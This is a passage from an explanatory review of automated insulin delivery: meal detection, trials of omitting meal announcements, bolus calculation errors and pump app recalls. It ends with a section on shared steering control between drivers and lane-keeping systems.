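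The sensor provides G, and the controller can calculate X from its record of delivered insulin. If the result is well above zero, glucose is entering the blood faster than predicted from that record, probably because of food.

A high Ra estimate can also have causes other than a meal. The calculation depends on the slope of a noisy signal, so small sensor errors become large errors in Ra. If illness has reduced the patient's insulin sensitivity, X is too high and the equation shows a meal that never happened. A blocked infusion set has the same effect, because the pump records insulin that did not reach the body. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (Thabit, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant whose glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin) stayed high because of a blockage. A meal detector that increased insulin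 delivery through the blocked set would not have helped. The staff gave a 1.5-unit correction and replaced the set, which resolved the problem within two hours.

Some commercial pumps include meal detection. MiniMed (2026) advertises a function that delivers extra insulin when a user occasionally misses or underestimates a meal dose. It still advises a bolus 15 to 20 minutes before eating, since a glucose-based detector cannot act until glucose starts to rise.

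Detecting the act of eating could save that time. Medtronic's registry entry *Evaluation of Meal Gesture Dosing in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes* describes a completed feasibility study in which an app linked to a pump triggered small insulin doses from eating gestures. The study took place in a clinic and had no comparison group. Gestures can show that someone is eating, but they are a poor guide to how much carbohydrate the meal contains, because a salad may take more forkfuls than a slice of cake.

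Ngabonziza and colleagues tried to detect missed announcements by turning glucose and insulin data into images. They used recordings from an earlier trial of automated insulin delivery, in which participants ate snacks without a bolus. Only five patients had enough usable snacks, with between 7 and 18 each.

The researchers labelled the period from 30 minutes before each snack to two hours after it as an unannounced meal, and the next two and a half hours as no meal. They compared the areas under the insulin and glucose curves using a formula derived from the minimal model, then arranged the results in a matrix and converted it to a greyscale image. A small neural network, trained separately for each patient, classified each image as meal or no meal.

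The network classified between 60% and 69% of the pictures correctly, depending on the patient. Guessing would achieve 50%, since the classes were equal in size. Even these results may be too favourable, because the researchers made between 26 and 30 pictures per class from each snack and do not say whether they kept all the pictures from one snack together when they split the data into training and test sets. The "no meal" periods also began only two hours after food, so the network may have learned to distinguish early from late digestion.

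The method would also be slow in practice because each picture needs data from the two hours after eating. By then the example patient would have absorbed 40 g of the 60 g meal.

A patient who fails to announce a meal misses the meal bolus, but the controller still responds to the rise in glucose. Ngabonziza and colleagues write that the pump injects no insulin in this case, which is wrong for the system in their own data. That system computed a small automatic dose every five minutes from the insulin on board and the speed at which glucose was changing, and they use these doses as an input to the pictures. In the trial by Thabit and colleagues, participants ate 60 g without an announcement, and the system delivered an average of 10.7 or 12.2 units over eight hours, depending on the type of insulin, including the basal supply.

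### Trials that change only the announcement

To measure the benefit of meal announcements, a trial has to vary only whether people make them and keep the algorithm, pump and insulin the same. Three trials come close to this.

Lal and colleagues summarise the smallest of them, Pancreas4ALL, which took place at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents, with a mean age of 17, used a locked version of AndroidAPS, a phone app that runs the OpenAPS algorithm. In random order, each spent three days entering carbohydrate in grams, three days giving only a rough description of each meal and three days not announcing meals at all. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05% when the participants entered grams and 0.0% in the other two conditions.

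Pancreas4ALL was a feasibility and safety study, and it was too small to rule out a worthwhile difference in time in range. It also covered only three days at a camp, so it provides little evidence about a school term.

CLOSE-IT, reported by Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, lasted longer and took place in ordinary life. All participants first used AndroidAPS with meal announcements for 12 weeks. Then 73 adults aged 18 to 70 were randomly assigned either to stop announcing meals (36 people) or to continue (37) for another 12 weeks. The main outcome was time in range over the last two weeks.

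| Group | Time in range before | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped announcing | 69% | 66% |
| Continued announcing | 70% | 69% |

After adjustment for the starting values, the group that stopped announcing did 2.2 percentage points worse, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. Lal and colleagues add that the investigators confirmed that participants followed the protocol. They also report that the two groups ate similar amounts of carbohydrate, so the group that stopped announcing did not protect its results by eating less. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

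CLOSE-IT was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than another by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, reports a margin of 7 percentage points and a result that met the criterion for non-inferiority (p = 0.009).

The margin was generous, given the international consensus Thabit and colleagues cite that even a 5-point change matters for the risk of damage to small blood vessels. CLOSE-IT rules out a loss of 7 points but not one of 5 or 6, so its result is compatible with both no loss and a clinically important one.

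The third trial tested Vivera, an algorithm that MiniMed is developing. Tirosh, Wheeler and colleagues published the results on 14 October 2026, and Isaacs reports them. Twenty-four adults spent three weeks announcing all meals, then three weeks announcing none, then three weeks announcing when they liked. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced all meals, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they announced as they liked. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%.

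In this study, participants spent about two hours a day less time in range (8.5 percentage points) when they made no announcements, and optional announcements recovered roughly a third of that. Because the phases followed one another, some of the difference could come from changes over time, such as fading enthusiasm. The participants also had unusually good control at the start, spending about 83% of their time in range on MiniMed's existing 780G system. Isaacs notes that nobody has yet tested Vivera in people with higher average glucose.

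Different starting points may explain much of the gap between CLOSE-IT and the Vivera study. The Vivera participants had more to lose by stopping announcements because they had gained a great deal from them. Without announcements they still did better than the CLOSE-IT participants (73.8% against 66%), but the people and systems differed, so this is weak evidence for ranking the algorithms. Someone who often forgets to bolus would probably lose less by stopping than someone who counts every gram of carbohydrate, but none of the three trials tested this directly.

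An intermediate option is to announce meals less precisely. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* compared simplified announcements with carbohydrate counting in 46 people aged 12 to 20, all using the CamAPS FX system. Thabit and colleagues report that simplified announcements were non-inferior. This suggests that an automated system can compensate for a rough estimate, but the study does not show what happens without one.

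### Trials that change something else

Most other trials of insulin delivery without meal announcements do not isolate the effect of omitting the announcements. The trials of CamAPS HX, CamDiab's system for use without announcements, compared it with conventional treatment, so participants gained automatic control at the same time as they stopped announcing meals.

*Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes the design of CLEAR, one of these trials. Its 26 participants, who had type 1 diabetes and high average glucose, used CamAPS HX for eight weeks and their usual pump with a glucose sensor for another eight. The investigators told them not to announce meals or take meal boluses, but they could still change the glucose target and use the Boost and Ease Off functions. A second phase made the same comparison in 24 adolescents.

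*Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar crossover trial against standard insulin therapy. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) reviews that trial and another in people on dialysis.

Two further trials varied the drugs participants took. Thabit and colleagues left the meal unannounced in both arms and compared ultra-rapid insulin, which the body absorbs faster, with standard insulin. AJMC's *Fully artificial pancreas falls short of achieving non inferiority to hybrid system* reports a trial in which participants in one arm made no announcements but took pramlintide, a drug that slows the absorption of food, while those in the other arm counted carbohydrate and did not take the drug.

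| Participants | No announcements | Comparison | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 adults with type 1 diabetes | CamAPS HX | Usual pump therapy with a sensor | 50.0% against 36.2% |
| 26 adults with type 2 diabetes | CamAPS HX | Standard insulin therapy | 66.3% against 32.3% |
| 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis | CamAPS HX | Conventional insulin therapy | 52.8% against 37.7% |
| 17 adults with type 1 diabetes | CamAPS FX with ultra-rapid insulin | The same system with standard insulin, also unannounced | 49.3% against 39.9% |
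| 24 patients | Automated delivery with pramlintide | Automated delivery with carbohydrate counting | 74.3% against 78.1% |

The first three rows show that automatic control without announcements can work much better than conventional treatment, at least for people whose glucose is poorly controlled, but not that announcements are unnecessary. In CLEAR, participants still spent half their time outside the target range, and the same system might have done better with announcements.

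The results for type 2 diabetes do not apply to type 1. Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin in response to a meal, independently of the pump. Kitsios and Trakatelli find that precise carbohydrate counting does not seem necessary for people with type 2, and that automated delivery improves their glucose as much during the day as at night. In type 1 diabetes, the improvement is much greater at night.

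The comparison of insulins shows how far a current controller lags behind the rise in glucose after a meal. Participants spent eight hours in a research facility and ate 60 g of carbohydrate at 11:00. Over the next four hours, their glucose was above 180 mg/dL 77% of the time with ultra-rapid insulin and 80% of the time with standard insulin. Lows were rare with both, so the controller tended to give too little insulin.

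Thabit and colleagues call the overall gain of 9.4 points clinically meaningful, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 points worse to 19.7 points better. The trial was too small to confirm the gain because results varied between people much more than the researchers had planned for.

Pramlintide addresses the same delay by spreading Ra over a longer period, which gives the insulin more time to act. Even so, the arm without announcements did 3.8 points worse and did not show non-inferiority within the 6-point margin. The drug probably helped that arm, so the difference may understate the value of carbohydrate counting.

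The choice of algorithm can matter more than any of this. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two open-source systems without announcements and found 58% time in range with AndroidAPS and 35% with Loop. Around lunch, the pigs also spent more time with low glucose on Loop (10%) than on AndroidAPS (1.4%). The gap in time in range was widest overnight, at 90% with AndroidAPS and 22% with Loop, so meal handling may not account for all of the difference. Results for one algorithm without announcements are therefore weak evidence about another.

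Records from ordinary use are also hard to interpret. Medtronic's *Study showed MiniMed™ 780G system achieved ADA-recommended time-in-range goals* (2026) reports on 54,553 users who had at least ten days without a bolus. On those days, people with the recommended settings spent 76.3% of the time in range, and people with other settings spent 69.3%. Users chose their own settings, and more careful users may have been more likely to choose the recommended ones, which could explain part of the difference. The analysis also does not show what users ate, and some may have skipped the bolus because they were hardly eating.

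Medtronic's announcement also cites a 2024 study of children and adolescents with contrasting results. Participants missed an average of 2.2 boluses a day, and each additional missed bolus was associated with a drop of nearly 10% in time in range. This study was also observational, and young people who miss many boluses may differ in other ways from those who miss few.

### Systems cleared for use without announcements

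By late 2026, regulators had cleared at least two systems that do not require users to announce meals: DBLG2 in the United States and CamAPS Liberty in Europe. Medtronic's January 2026 statement that all automated systems are labelled as requiring meal boluses was therefore too broad.

Most products still required users to announce meals, MedTech Dive reports, and HCPLive adds that users also have to announce exercise and even sleep. The best randomised evidence on announcements comes from CLOSE-IT, which used an open-source algorithm. Anyone willing to set up the algorithm can use it, but Lal and colleagues note that such systems have usually not received regulatory clearance.

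The large pump makers are further behind. In November 2026, MiniMed still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational. MedTech Dive reported that the company's main trial of Vivera was about halfway to full enrolment and that it was studying the algorithm in both type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Earlier in the year, MedTech Dive reported that Tandem planned to apply to the FDA in 2027 and that Insulet aimed to launch its system in 2028.

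Until then, the status of deliberately skipping meal boluses depends on the system. Medtronic calls it an unapproved use of the MiniMed 780G and advises against it, while the maker of CamAPS Liberty intends its system to be used that way.

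## Direct input to an insulin pump

A pump user can change the insulin dose without switching automatic control off. There are five kinds of entry:

| Entry | Example | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate amount | 60 g for lunch | h, through the bolus that the pump calculates |
| Rough meal size | A medium lunch, or the same 45 g for every meal | h, through a bolus that the pump works out from the category |
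| Manual dose | 2 units, chosen by the user | h |
| Exercise target | 150 mg/dL for the next two hours | r |
| Personal settings | 1 unit for every 8 g instead of every 10 g | K, the controller's rule |

K is fixed in the equations for the hybrid loop, but changing the settings alters it. A wrong carbohydrate ratio makes the insulin dose wrong at every meal until someone corrects it, whereas a wrong carbohydrate entry affects only one meal.

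Products differ in how many settings they offer. Lal and colleagues find that OpenAPS has the most, and that commercial systems are simpler to use but harder to fit to one person. The iLet is at the other extreme, and its maker, Beta Bionics (2026), says the algorithm determines every dose by itself. The next version, which was awaiting FDA clearance in September 2026, lets the clinician choose among three forms of the algorithm, one of which responds more mildly to high glucose.

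### Announcement as feedforward

Feedback acts on an error that has already appeared. Feedforward acts on information about a disturbance before the disturbance has moved the plant. A controller with both gives the command

u = K(y, r) + F(a)

where a is the announced carbohydrate and F converts it into insulin. F(a) is the part of h that comes from the announcement.

The plant determines the right F. For the example patient, F is the dosing ratio, 0.1 unit per gram of carbohydrate. If the announcement is wrong, feedback must correct the remaining glucose error, which is 4.5 mg/dL for every gram of difference between the carbohydrate eaten and the amount entered.

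Feedforward avoids the trade-off between speed and overshoot that limits a controller working from readings alone. Because the feedforward term F does not depend on the reading, a late or noisy sensor cannot make it overshoot, but F also cannot correct itself. If the user never eats the food, only the feedback part can respond, and only after glucose falls.

The cancellation is exact over the whole meal but not minute by minute, because food often reaches the blood before the insulin does. This is why people take the bolus some minutes before eating. Lal and colleagues describe open-source users who give only a small bolus at the start of a meal and leave the rest to the algorithm. The small bolus gets insulin working during the first half hour, when glucose readings show little of the meal's effect.

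### The bolus calculation

The usual calculation has three terms. For the example patient, with C grams of carbohydrate and a reading of G, it is

dose = C/10 + (G − 110)/45 − insulin on board

People who inject insulin can do the same arithmetic on paper. *Automated bolus advisor control and usability study (ABACUS)* is the protocol for a trial testing whether an automatic calculator gives them better glucose control than training alone.

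Suppose the patient is about to eat 60 g, the reading is 200 mg/dL and 1.5 units are still on board:

60/10 + (200 − 110)/45 − 1.5 = 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units

The food would raise glucose from 200 to 470 mg/dL. The 6.5 new units of insulin and the 1.5 earlier units lower it by 360 mg/dL, to 110.

Only the first term is feedforward. The second is feedback, because it responds to an error that the sensor has already measured. The third prevents the pump from correcting the same high reading twice.

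If the patient enters 90 g by mistake but eats 60 g, the first term becomes 9 and the dose rises to 9.5 units. The extra 3 units are enough to lower glucose by a further 135 mg/dL, which would cause a severe low.

The controller can compensate by withholding basal insulin, but withholding 3 units takes three hours. The effect is also slow, because withholding basal removes only insulin that would have acted later. The table below uses the same assumptions about food and insulin as the earlier meal calculation.

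| When the controller stops basal insulin | Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | When the lowest point comes |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the bolus | 47 | After about 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 45 minutes later | 28 | After about 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Never | 15 | After about 2 hours |

With the correct dose, glucose would not have fallen below 107 mg/dL. These figures are as idealised as the earlier ones, so they are useful mainly for comparing the rows. The first row is also optimistic, because the controller starts from a reading of 200 mg/dL and a record of 90 g, and nothing prompts it to stop the basal supply until glucose falls faster than it predicted. Eating the missing 30 g would be a better remedy for the patient.

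Entering too few carbohydrates is much easier to correct than entering too many. If the patient enters 30 g and eats 60 g, the dose is 3 units too small, and glucose would settle at 245 mg/dL without correction. The controller can deliver the missing insulin itself. The patient has high glucose for some hours, which is harmful if it happens every day but is not an emergency.

The calculation can also go wrong when every entry is correct. At the 2026 American Diabetes Association meeting, Dessi Zaharieva of Stanford University distinguished two measures of insulin on board, as reported in Close Concerns' *ADA 2026 Day #1 Highlights* (2026). The traditional measure includes only boluses, while the net measure also includes the controller's changes to scheduled basal delivery and can therefore be negative. In data from 141 adults using automated insulin delivery, Zaharieva linked negative net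 values before a meal to glucose excursions after it.

Suppose the controller withholds the example patient's basal insulin for the hour before dinner to prevent an afternoon low. On the assumptions above, the patient then has about 0.7 units less insulin on board than if basal delivery had continued. A calculator that counts only boluses shows zero insulin on board and doesn't account for this shortfall. The dinner dose is therefore 0.7 units too small, and glucose ends up about 33 mg/dL too high unless the controller makes up the difference.

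### How entries go wrong

Miscounting carbohydrates is the simplest error. A 20% mistake on a 60 g meal is 12 g, which corresponds to 54 mg/dL of blood glucose. Lal and colleagues write that estimating carbohydrates accurately and bolusing regularly are frequent problems for younger users and for people who have to bolus often.

Entering a meal late can lead to too large a dose even if the carbohydrate count is correct. Suppose the patient starts a 60 g meal at 110 mg/dL and remembers the bolus 45 minutes later. By then the gut has absorbed 15 g, and a controller with a gain of 1 has delivered 1.5 units, of which about 1.2 have yet to act. The reading is about 163 mg/dL. If the patient now enters 60 g, the pump calculates 6 units for the food, adds 1.2 for the reading and subtracts 1.2 for insulin on board. But only 45 g is still in the gut, so the correct dose is 4.5 units. The extra 1.5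 units would lower glucose to about 42 mg/dL if basal delivery continued.

Duplicate entries occur when a parent and a child both announce the same lunch, or when someone doubts that the first entry went through. The pump's calculator cannot distinguish a duplicate from a real second helping, so its response to both depends on how it treats insulin on board. If it subtracts all insulin on board from the whole dose, a second entry of 60 g straight after the first produces no insulin, because 6 units are already on board. A real second helping would then go uncovered, because those 6 units are needed for the first. If the pump subtracts insulin on board only from the correction, it delivers another 6 units in either case.

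A user may also enter carbohydrate that they don't eat. Sometimes the plan changes after the bolus, as when the example patient announced 60 g and ate 20 g. Someone who thinks the pump is responding too slowly might instead enter 20 g they don't intend to eat, to get 2 more units of insulin. If the system learns from past meals, the false entry could also affect later doses.

Stacking means giving a new dose for a high reading that earlier insulin is already bringing down. In an automated system, the controller may have delivered that earlier insulin without the user noticing. Suppose the reading is 200 mg/dL, no food is left in the gut, and the controller's corrections have left 1.5 units of insulin on board. The calculator would propose half a unit. A user who considers only the reading and manually orders 2 units gets 1.5 units too many, enough to lower glucose by a further 67 mg/dL.

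Active insulin time, a personal setting that determines how long the pump counts a dose as active, can cause a milder form of stacking. Under the assumptions used here, if the patient took 4 units two hours ago, about 1 unit has yet to act. With the setting at two hours, the pump counts none of that unit and may deliver more insulin to replace it. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* gives two hours as the recommended value for that pump, together with a target of 100 mg/dL. Insulin lasts longer than two hours, so the setting is best understood as a way to make the pump correct more readily.

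### What pump records show

Pump records show missed meals better than wrong carbohydrate counts, because the pump has no independent measure of what the user ate. Even missed meals are hard to confirm. In the MiniMed study of children and young adults, participants entered 4.15 meals a day at the start and 3.82 at the first follow-up on the recommended settings, and the carbohydrate they declared fell from 3.94 to 3.70 g per kilogram of body weight. They may have eaten less, or they may have stopped announcing some snacks because the pump was handling them. Automatic corrections rose from 0.14 to 0.17 units per kilogram a day, while total insulin did not change significantly.

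Researchers have long linked frequent boluses with better glucose control. *Comparison of three insulin bolus calculators to increase time in range* (Montanari, Gabbay and Dib, 2022) describes a strong association in type 1 diabetes between bolus frequency and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. Its participants used injections or conventional pumps, so they had no controller to make up for a missed dose.

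A similar pattern appears with automation. *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* divides users of the MiniMed 780G by whether they spent at least half their time between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Those who did received 46% of their insulin as manual boluses and 14% as automatic corrections. The others received 35% and 21%. The first group spent 82.6% of the time in range and 1.5% below 70 mg/dL, compared with 69.9% and 0.8% for the second.

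The pump makes automatic corrections because glucose is high, so a large share of corrections is partly a result of poor control. People who bolus carefully may also eat more regularly or replace their infusion sets on time. It is therefore unclear whether manual boluses themselves improved control.

The STRIVE trial comes closer to a test, because it followed the same people as they reduced their boluses. Insulet enrolled 98 people with type 1 diabetes and 34 with type 2 to compare its Omnipod 5 pump with a newer algorithm, Omnipod 6. The newer algorithm has a lower glucose target and can deliver up to 50% more automated insulin. After the comparison, everyone used Omnipod 6 for another four or six weeks and tried to take no more than three boluses a day.

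According to Close Concerns, participants with type 1 diabetes went from 5.4 boluses a day to 3.2, and time in range among those aged 14 and over fell from 77% to 76%. Participants with type 2 diabetes went from 3.7 boluses a day to 2.5, and their time in range fell from 76% to 74%. Total insulin stayed about the same.

This loss is much smaller than the observational figures would suggest. However, the reduced-bolus phase always came last, no randomised group kept bolusing, and most participants already had good control. They could also still bolus for their largest meals. The result suggests that a stronger controller can make up for some omitted boluses, but not that bolus frequency no longer matters.

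### Errors in the interface

Sometimes the user enters the right number and the software changes it. In 2023, Insulet recalled the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones because its bolus calculator dropped the decimal point if the user typed it first, so an entry of ".5" became 5 units. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

For the example patient, the extra 4.5 units could lower glucose by about 200 mg/dL, far more than the controller could offset in time. A maximum-dose limit might not help, because 5 units is a normal dose for a meal. The user could catch the error only by rereading the number before confirming it.

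Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app in 2024 because the app could crash and restart repeatedly. The extra communication drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. A software failure on a phone that only displays readings and sends commands can therefore interrupt insulin delivery, even when the user has entered everything correctly.

### Precise counts and rough estimates

If feedback can correct part of a wrong count, users may not need to count carbohydrates precisely. The simplest alternative is to enter the same amount for every meal. A person who always enters 45 g and eats between 30 and 60 g is never wrong by more than 15 g, or 1.5 units at the example patient's ratio. The controller has to withhold basal insulin for an hour and a half after a 30 g meal and add 1.5 units after a 60 g meal. But for a 120 g meal, the same entry would leave the bolus 7.5 units short.

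Lal and colleagues describe a crossover trial of this approach in 32 adults, using AndroidAPS. During a one-week run-in, the investigators recorded each person's typical meals and tailored a fixed dose to them. Participants then entered every meal as 50 g. Over two weeks, time in range was 79.2%, compared with 73.4% on conventional treatment without automatic control. As in the CamAPS HX trials, participants also gained automatic control, so the result does not show how much the rough entry worsened glucose control. SMASH and Pancreas4ALL are better evidence that this effect is small.

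Clinics have begun to use fixed entries for patients with type 2 diabetes. Tandem's *Control-IQ+ Supports All Bolusing Behavior* offers them worksheets for coaching patients in simplified boluses. Isaacs suggests that patients using twiist, a pump whose algorithm descends from the open-source system Loop, could enter 45 g of carbohydrate for each meal while the clinician adjusts the carbohydrate ratio. The entry then signals only that the patient is having a meal, and the ratio determines the dose.

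Rough categories instead require the user to be consistent. If a system learns how much insulin goes with a "medium" lunch, the user has to mean roughly the same thing by "medium" every day. Someone who starts calling large lunches medium will teach the system to give too much insulin for lunches that really are medium. Lal and colleagues point out that open-source systems do not adapt to announcements, so their users can count one meal, estimate the next and leave the third to the algorithm.

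### Results of commercial hybrid systems

Trials of whole systems might show whether precise counting is worth the effort. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 randomised trials in which 2,228 people with type 1 diabetes used one of seven systems. Time in range averaged 70.8% in trials whose participants had a mean age of 18 or over, and 64.1% in the others. The table gives the results by system, with 95% confidence intervals for the first set of adult figures.

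| System | Trials | Adults | Adults, adjusted to a starting HbA1c of 7.5% | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 10 | 74.4% (69.7–79.1) | 76.4% | 59.3% |
| CamAPS FX | 5 | 72.4% (57.8–87.0) | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Control-IQ | 7 | 71.8% (69.4–74.2) | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| MiniMed 670G | 9 | 69.3% (65.8–72.7) | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| iLet | 2 | 69.0% (67.5–70.5) | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| DBLG1 | 3 | 67.9% (66.2–69.6) | 68.8% | 66.2% |
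| Omnipod 5 | 2 | 63.1% (59.4–66.8) | 66.1% | No trials |

With the iLet, users enter a rough meal size. Among adults, its adjusted result is about one percentage point below Control-IQ's, and the confidence intervals overlap. The adjusted gap is wider among younger participants, at 61.8% for the iLet and 68.5% for Control-IQ. This might mean that rough entries work less well for children, but the iLet's figures come from one trial in each age group, and the two systems also differ in their algorithms, targets and settings.

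The table does not reliably show which system is best. Di Molfetta and colleagues used only the closed-loop arm of each trial, so the comparisons between systems are not randomised. Only one of the 37 trials compared two of the systems directly. The trials also differed in their glucose sensors and participants. The MiniMed 780G has the highest figure for adults and the lowest for under-18s, probably because two of its three trials in the younger group enrolled people with a very high starting HbA1c, above 9.5%.

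Omnipod 5's results show how much the choice of participants matters. It reached 63.1% in these trials, but 73% in STRIVE among people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over. That ten-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest products in the adult column. The STRIVE group had already used the system for at least three months, and the study's type 1 participants as a whole started with an average HbA1c of 6.9%.

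The newest large trial in type 2 diabetes tested twiist. Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) reports that 307 adults at 30 American sites used the pump for 13 weeks, and Isaacs adds that few of them counted carbohydrates at the start. Site staff chose each person's settings from their previous insulin doses and glucose readings. People with the highest average glucose began with a target of 175 mg/dL, and staff lowered targets after three weeks if there were no safety concerns.

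Average HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.4%, and time in range rose from 57% to 73%. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.66% to 0.36%, and no participants had severe hypoglycemia. Close Concerns reports that insulin use among participants who had been taking both basal and mealtime insulin fell from 92 units a day to 72 by the end. Carol Levy and colleagues published the trial in *Diabetes Care* on 7 October 2026. Later that month, Isaacs reported that twiist had been cleared for type 2 diabetes.

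The twiist trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from closer attention and better-chosen settings. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), which tested Control-IQ+, also over 13 weeks, HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with automated delivery and by 0.3 points in the control group, according to HCPLive's *twiist AID System Improves HbA1c, Time in Range* (2026). If the twiist participants would also have improved by 0.3 points without the pump, the pump accounts for about 0.4 points of their 0.7-point improvement.

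## Steering and other controls shared with the machine

A pump user takes a moment to order a bolus, then leaves the controller to work alone until the next meal. A driver who holds the wheel while lane-keeping is on steers at the same time as the controller, sometimes for hours. Engineers call this shared control. Since the front wheels can point in only one direction, the designer has to choose a rule for combining the two commands.

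### Averaging two commands

The simplest rule, known as blending, takes a weighted average:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

The weight a is the person's share of the control. When a is 1, the person steers alone, and when a is 0, the controller does. The equation for the hybrid loop added the person's command h to the controller's in full, whereas blending increases one side's share only by reducing the other's.

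Blending works well when the two commands are similar. Suppose a crate 1 m wide lies in the middle of the example car's lane. The car is 1.9 m wide, so it has to move at least 1.45 m sideways to miss the crate. The driver steers to move 2 m to the left, and the controller steers to move 2 m to the right. Either command alone would avoid the crate, but with equal weights they cancel and the car hits it. At a = 0.7 the car moves only 0.8 m to the left and still hits the crate. It misses only if one command has more than about 86% of the weight.

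*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes the general problem that averaging a safe human input with a safe machine input can produce an unsafe path. The blending rule reduces everything the machine has computed to one preferred path, and the person may not choose that path or one near it.

One way to avoid bad averages is to restrict a to 0 or 1, so that one side always has full control. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats this switching as a special case of blending. With switching, however, the system has to choose correctly who steers, and the car may jerk when control changes.

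Intermediate weights are also hard to set. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) states that the right value of a depends on the task, the person's skill, intentions and preferences, and how uncertain the machine's plan is.

### Forces felt at the wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and only the wheel's position steers the car. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, divide the controller's work into two steps. It first computes the best steering angle from the car's position and the road. It then pulls the wheel toward that angle like a spring, with more torque the further the wheel is from it. In one of their lane-keeping systems, the controller used the sideways error it predicted 0.7 seconds ahead, or 21 m down the road for the example car.

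The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, one that the driver can stiffen by tensing opposing muscles. If the driver aims for the angle θ_h with stiffness k_h, and the controller aims for θ_m with stiffness k_m, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

θ = (k_h·θ_h + k_m·θ_m)/(k_h + k_m)

This leaves out the wheel's tendency to return to the centre. The result is again a weighted average, with a = k_h/(k_h + k_m), but the driver now changes the weight from moment to moment by gripping harder or relaxing, and feels any conflict with the machine as a force.

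Suppose both springs have a stiffness of 1 N·m per degree, and the driver aims for 10 degrees left while the controller aims for 10 degrees right. The wheel stays straight, as it did with equal blending, but the driver has to apply 10 N·m to keep it there and can tell at once that something is wrong. Designers can also limit the motor's torque. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes a simulator in which the guidance torque could not exceed 5 N·m, so drivers could always overpower it. With that limit, the wheel in this example would turn 5 degrees left, or 7.5 degrees if the driver's arms were twice as stiff.

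The main design choice is the controller's spring stiffness. A stiff spring holds the lane precisely but is hard for the driver to overpower, while a weak one gives way easily but lets a crosswind push the car off course. Abbink and colleagues note that no user study of a fixed-stiffness system explained how the designers chose the value, and that trial and error seemed to be the usual method. Their own systems vary the stiffness, for example raising it as the car nears the edge of the lane.

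Steering guidance can also help a driver avoid an obstacle such as a crate. In a 2010 experiment summarised by Abbink and colleagues, Della Penna and colleagues reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that led into the obstacle. In very urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel pushed away from that angle in whichever direction the driver began to turn. The driver chose the side, and the guidance then helped complete the manoeuvre. In a driving simulator, people crashed less often, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with this system than with manual steering.

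Some systems that apply force to the control instead use a "mixed-input" design, in which the controller's command goes to the vehicle separately and the person's is added to it. Abbink and colleagues describe an aircraft system in which the automatic controller's command passed through unchanged when the stick was centred. The pilot felt that command as a push on the stick and had to resist it to keep the stick centred. They argue that this makes it hard for the pilot to know when to disagree, because the stick's position no longer shows what command the aircraft is receiving.

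### Guidance in driving experiments

Most experiments on haptic guidance use simulators and few drivers. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports one in which 18 participants made double lane changes while attentive and while distracted. They drove with no guidance, with guidance of fixed strength, and with adaptive guidance, whose strength depended on the electrical activity of their forearm muscles. In both states, workload and the risk of leaving the lane were lowest with the adaptive guidance.

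Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed guidance, which shortened the manoeuvre. A looser grip helps when the guidance is right, but when the guidance is wrong, it reduces the driver's weight in the average just when the driver is least likely to notice the error. In the spring model, a driver who starts as stiff as the controller and then relaxes to half that stiffness goes from 50% of the weight to 33%.

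A system that adapts to a driver's grip has to interpret it, because a tight grip might mean that the driver wants to take over, or that the driver is struggling and would welcome more help. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes an experiment that tried both interpretations. Ten people drove at a fixed 50 km/h under five conditions: no guidance, normal guidance, strong guidance, guidance that weakened as they gripped harder, and guidance that strengthened as they gripped harder. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues instead had eight people set the strength of the guidance directly through grip force. They suggest using grip force as a manual override if the guidance fails.

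The clearest evidence on wrong guidance comes from an experiment that Griffiths and Gillespie published in 2005. Abbink and colleagues, who do not give the number of participants, report that haptic guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand on drivers by about 29%. The experimenters then put objects in the path the guidance followed, so that drivers had to steer against it. Drivers used more effort and hit more objects than they did without assistance, although Griffiths and Gillespie had kept the guidance weak so that drivers could still change lanes.

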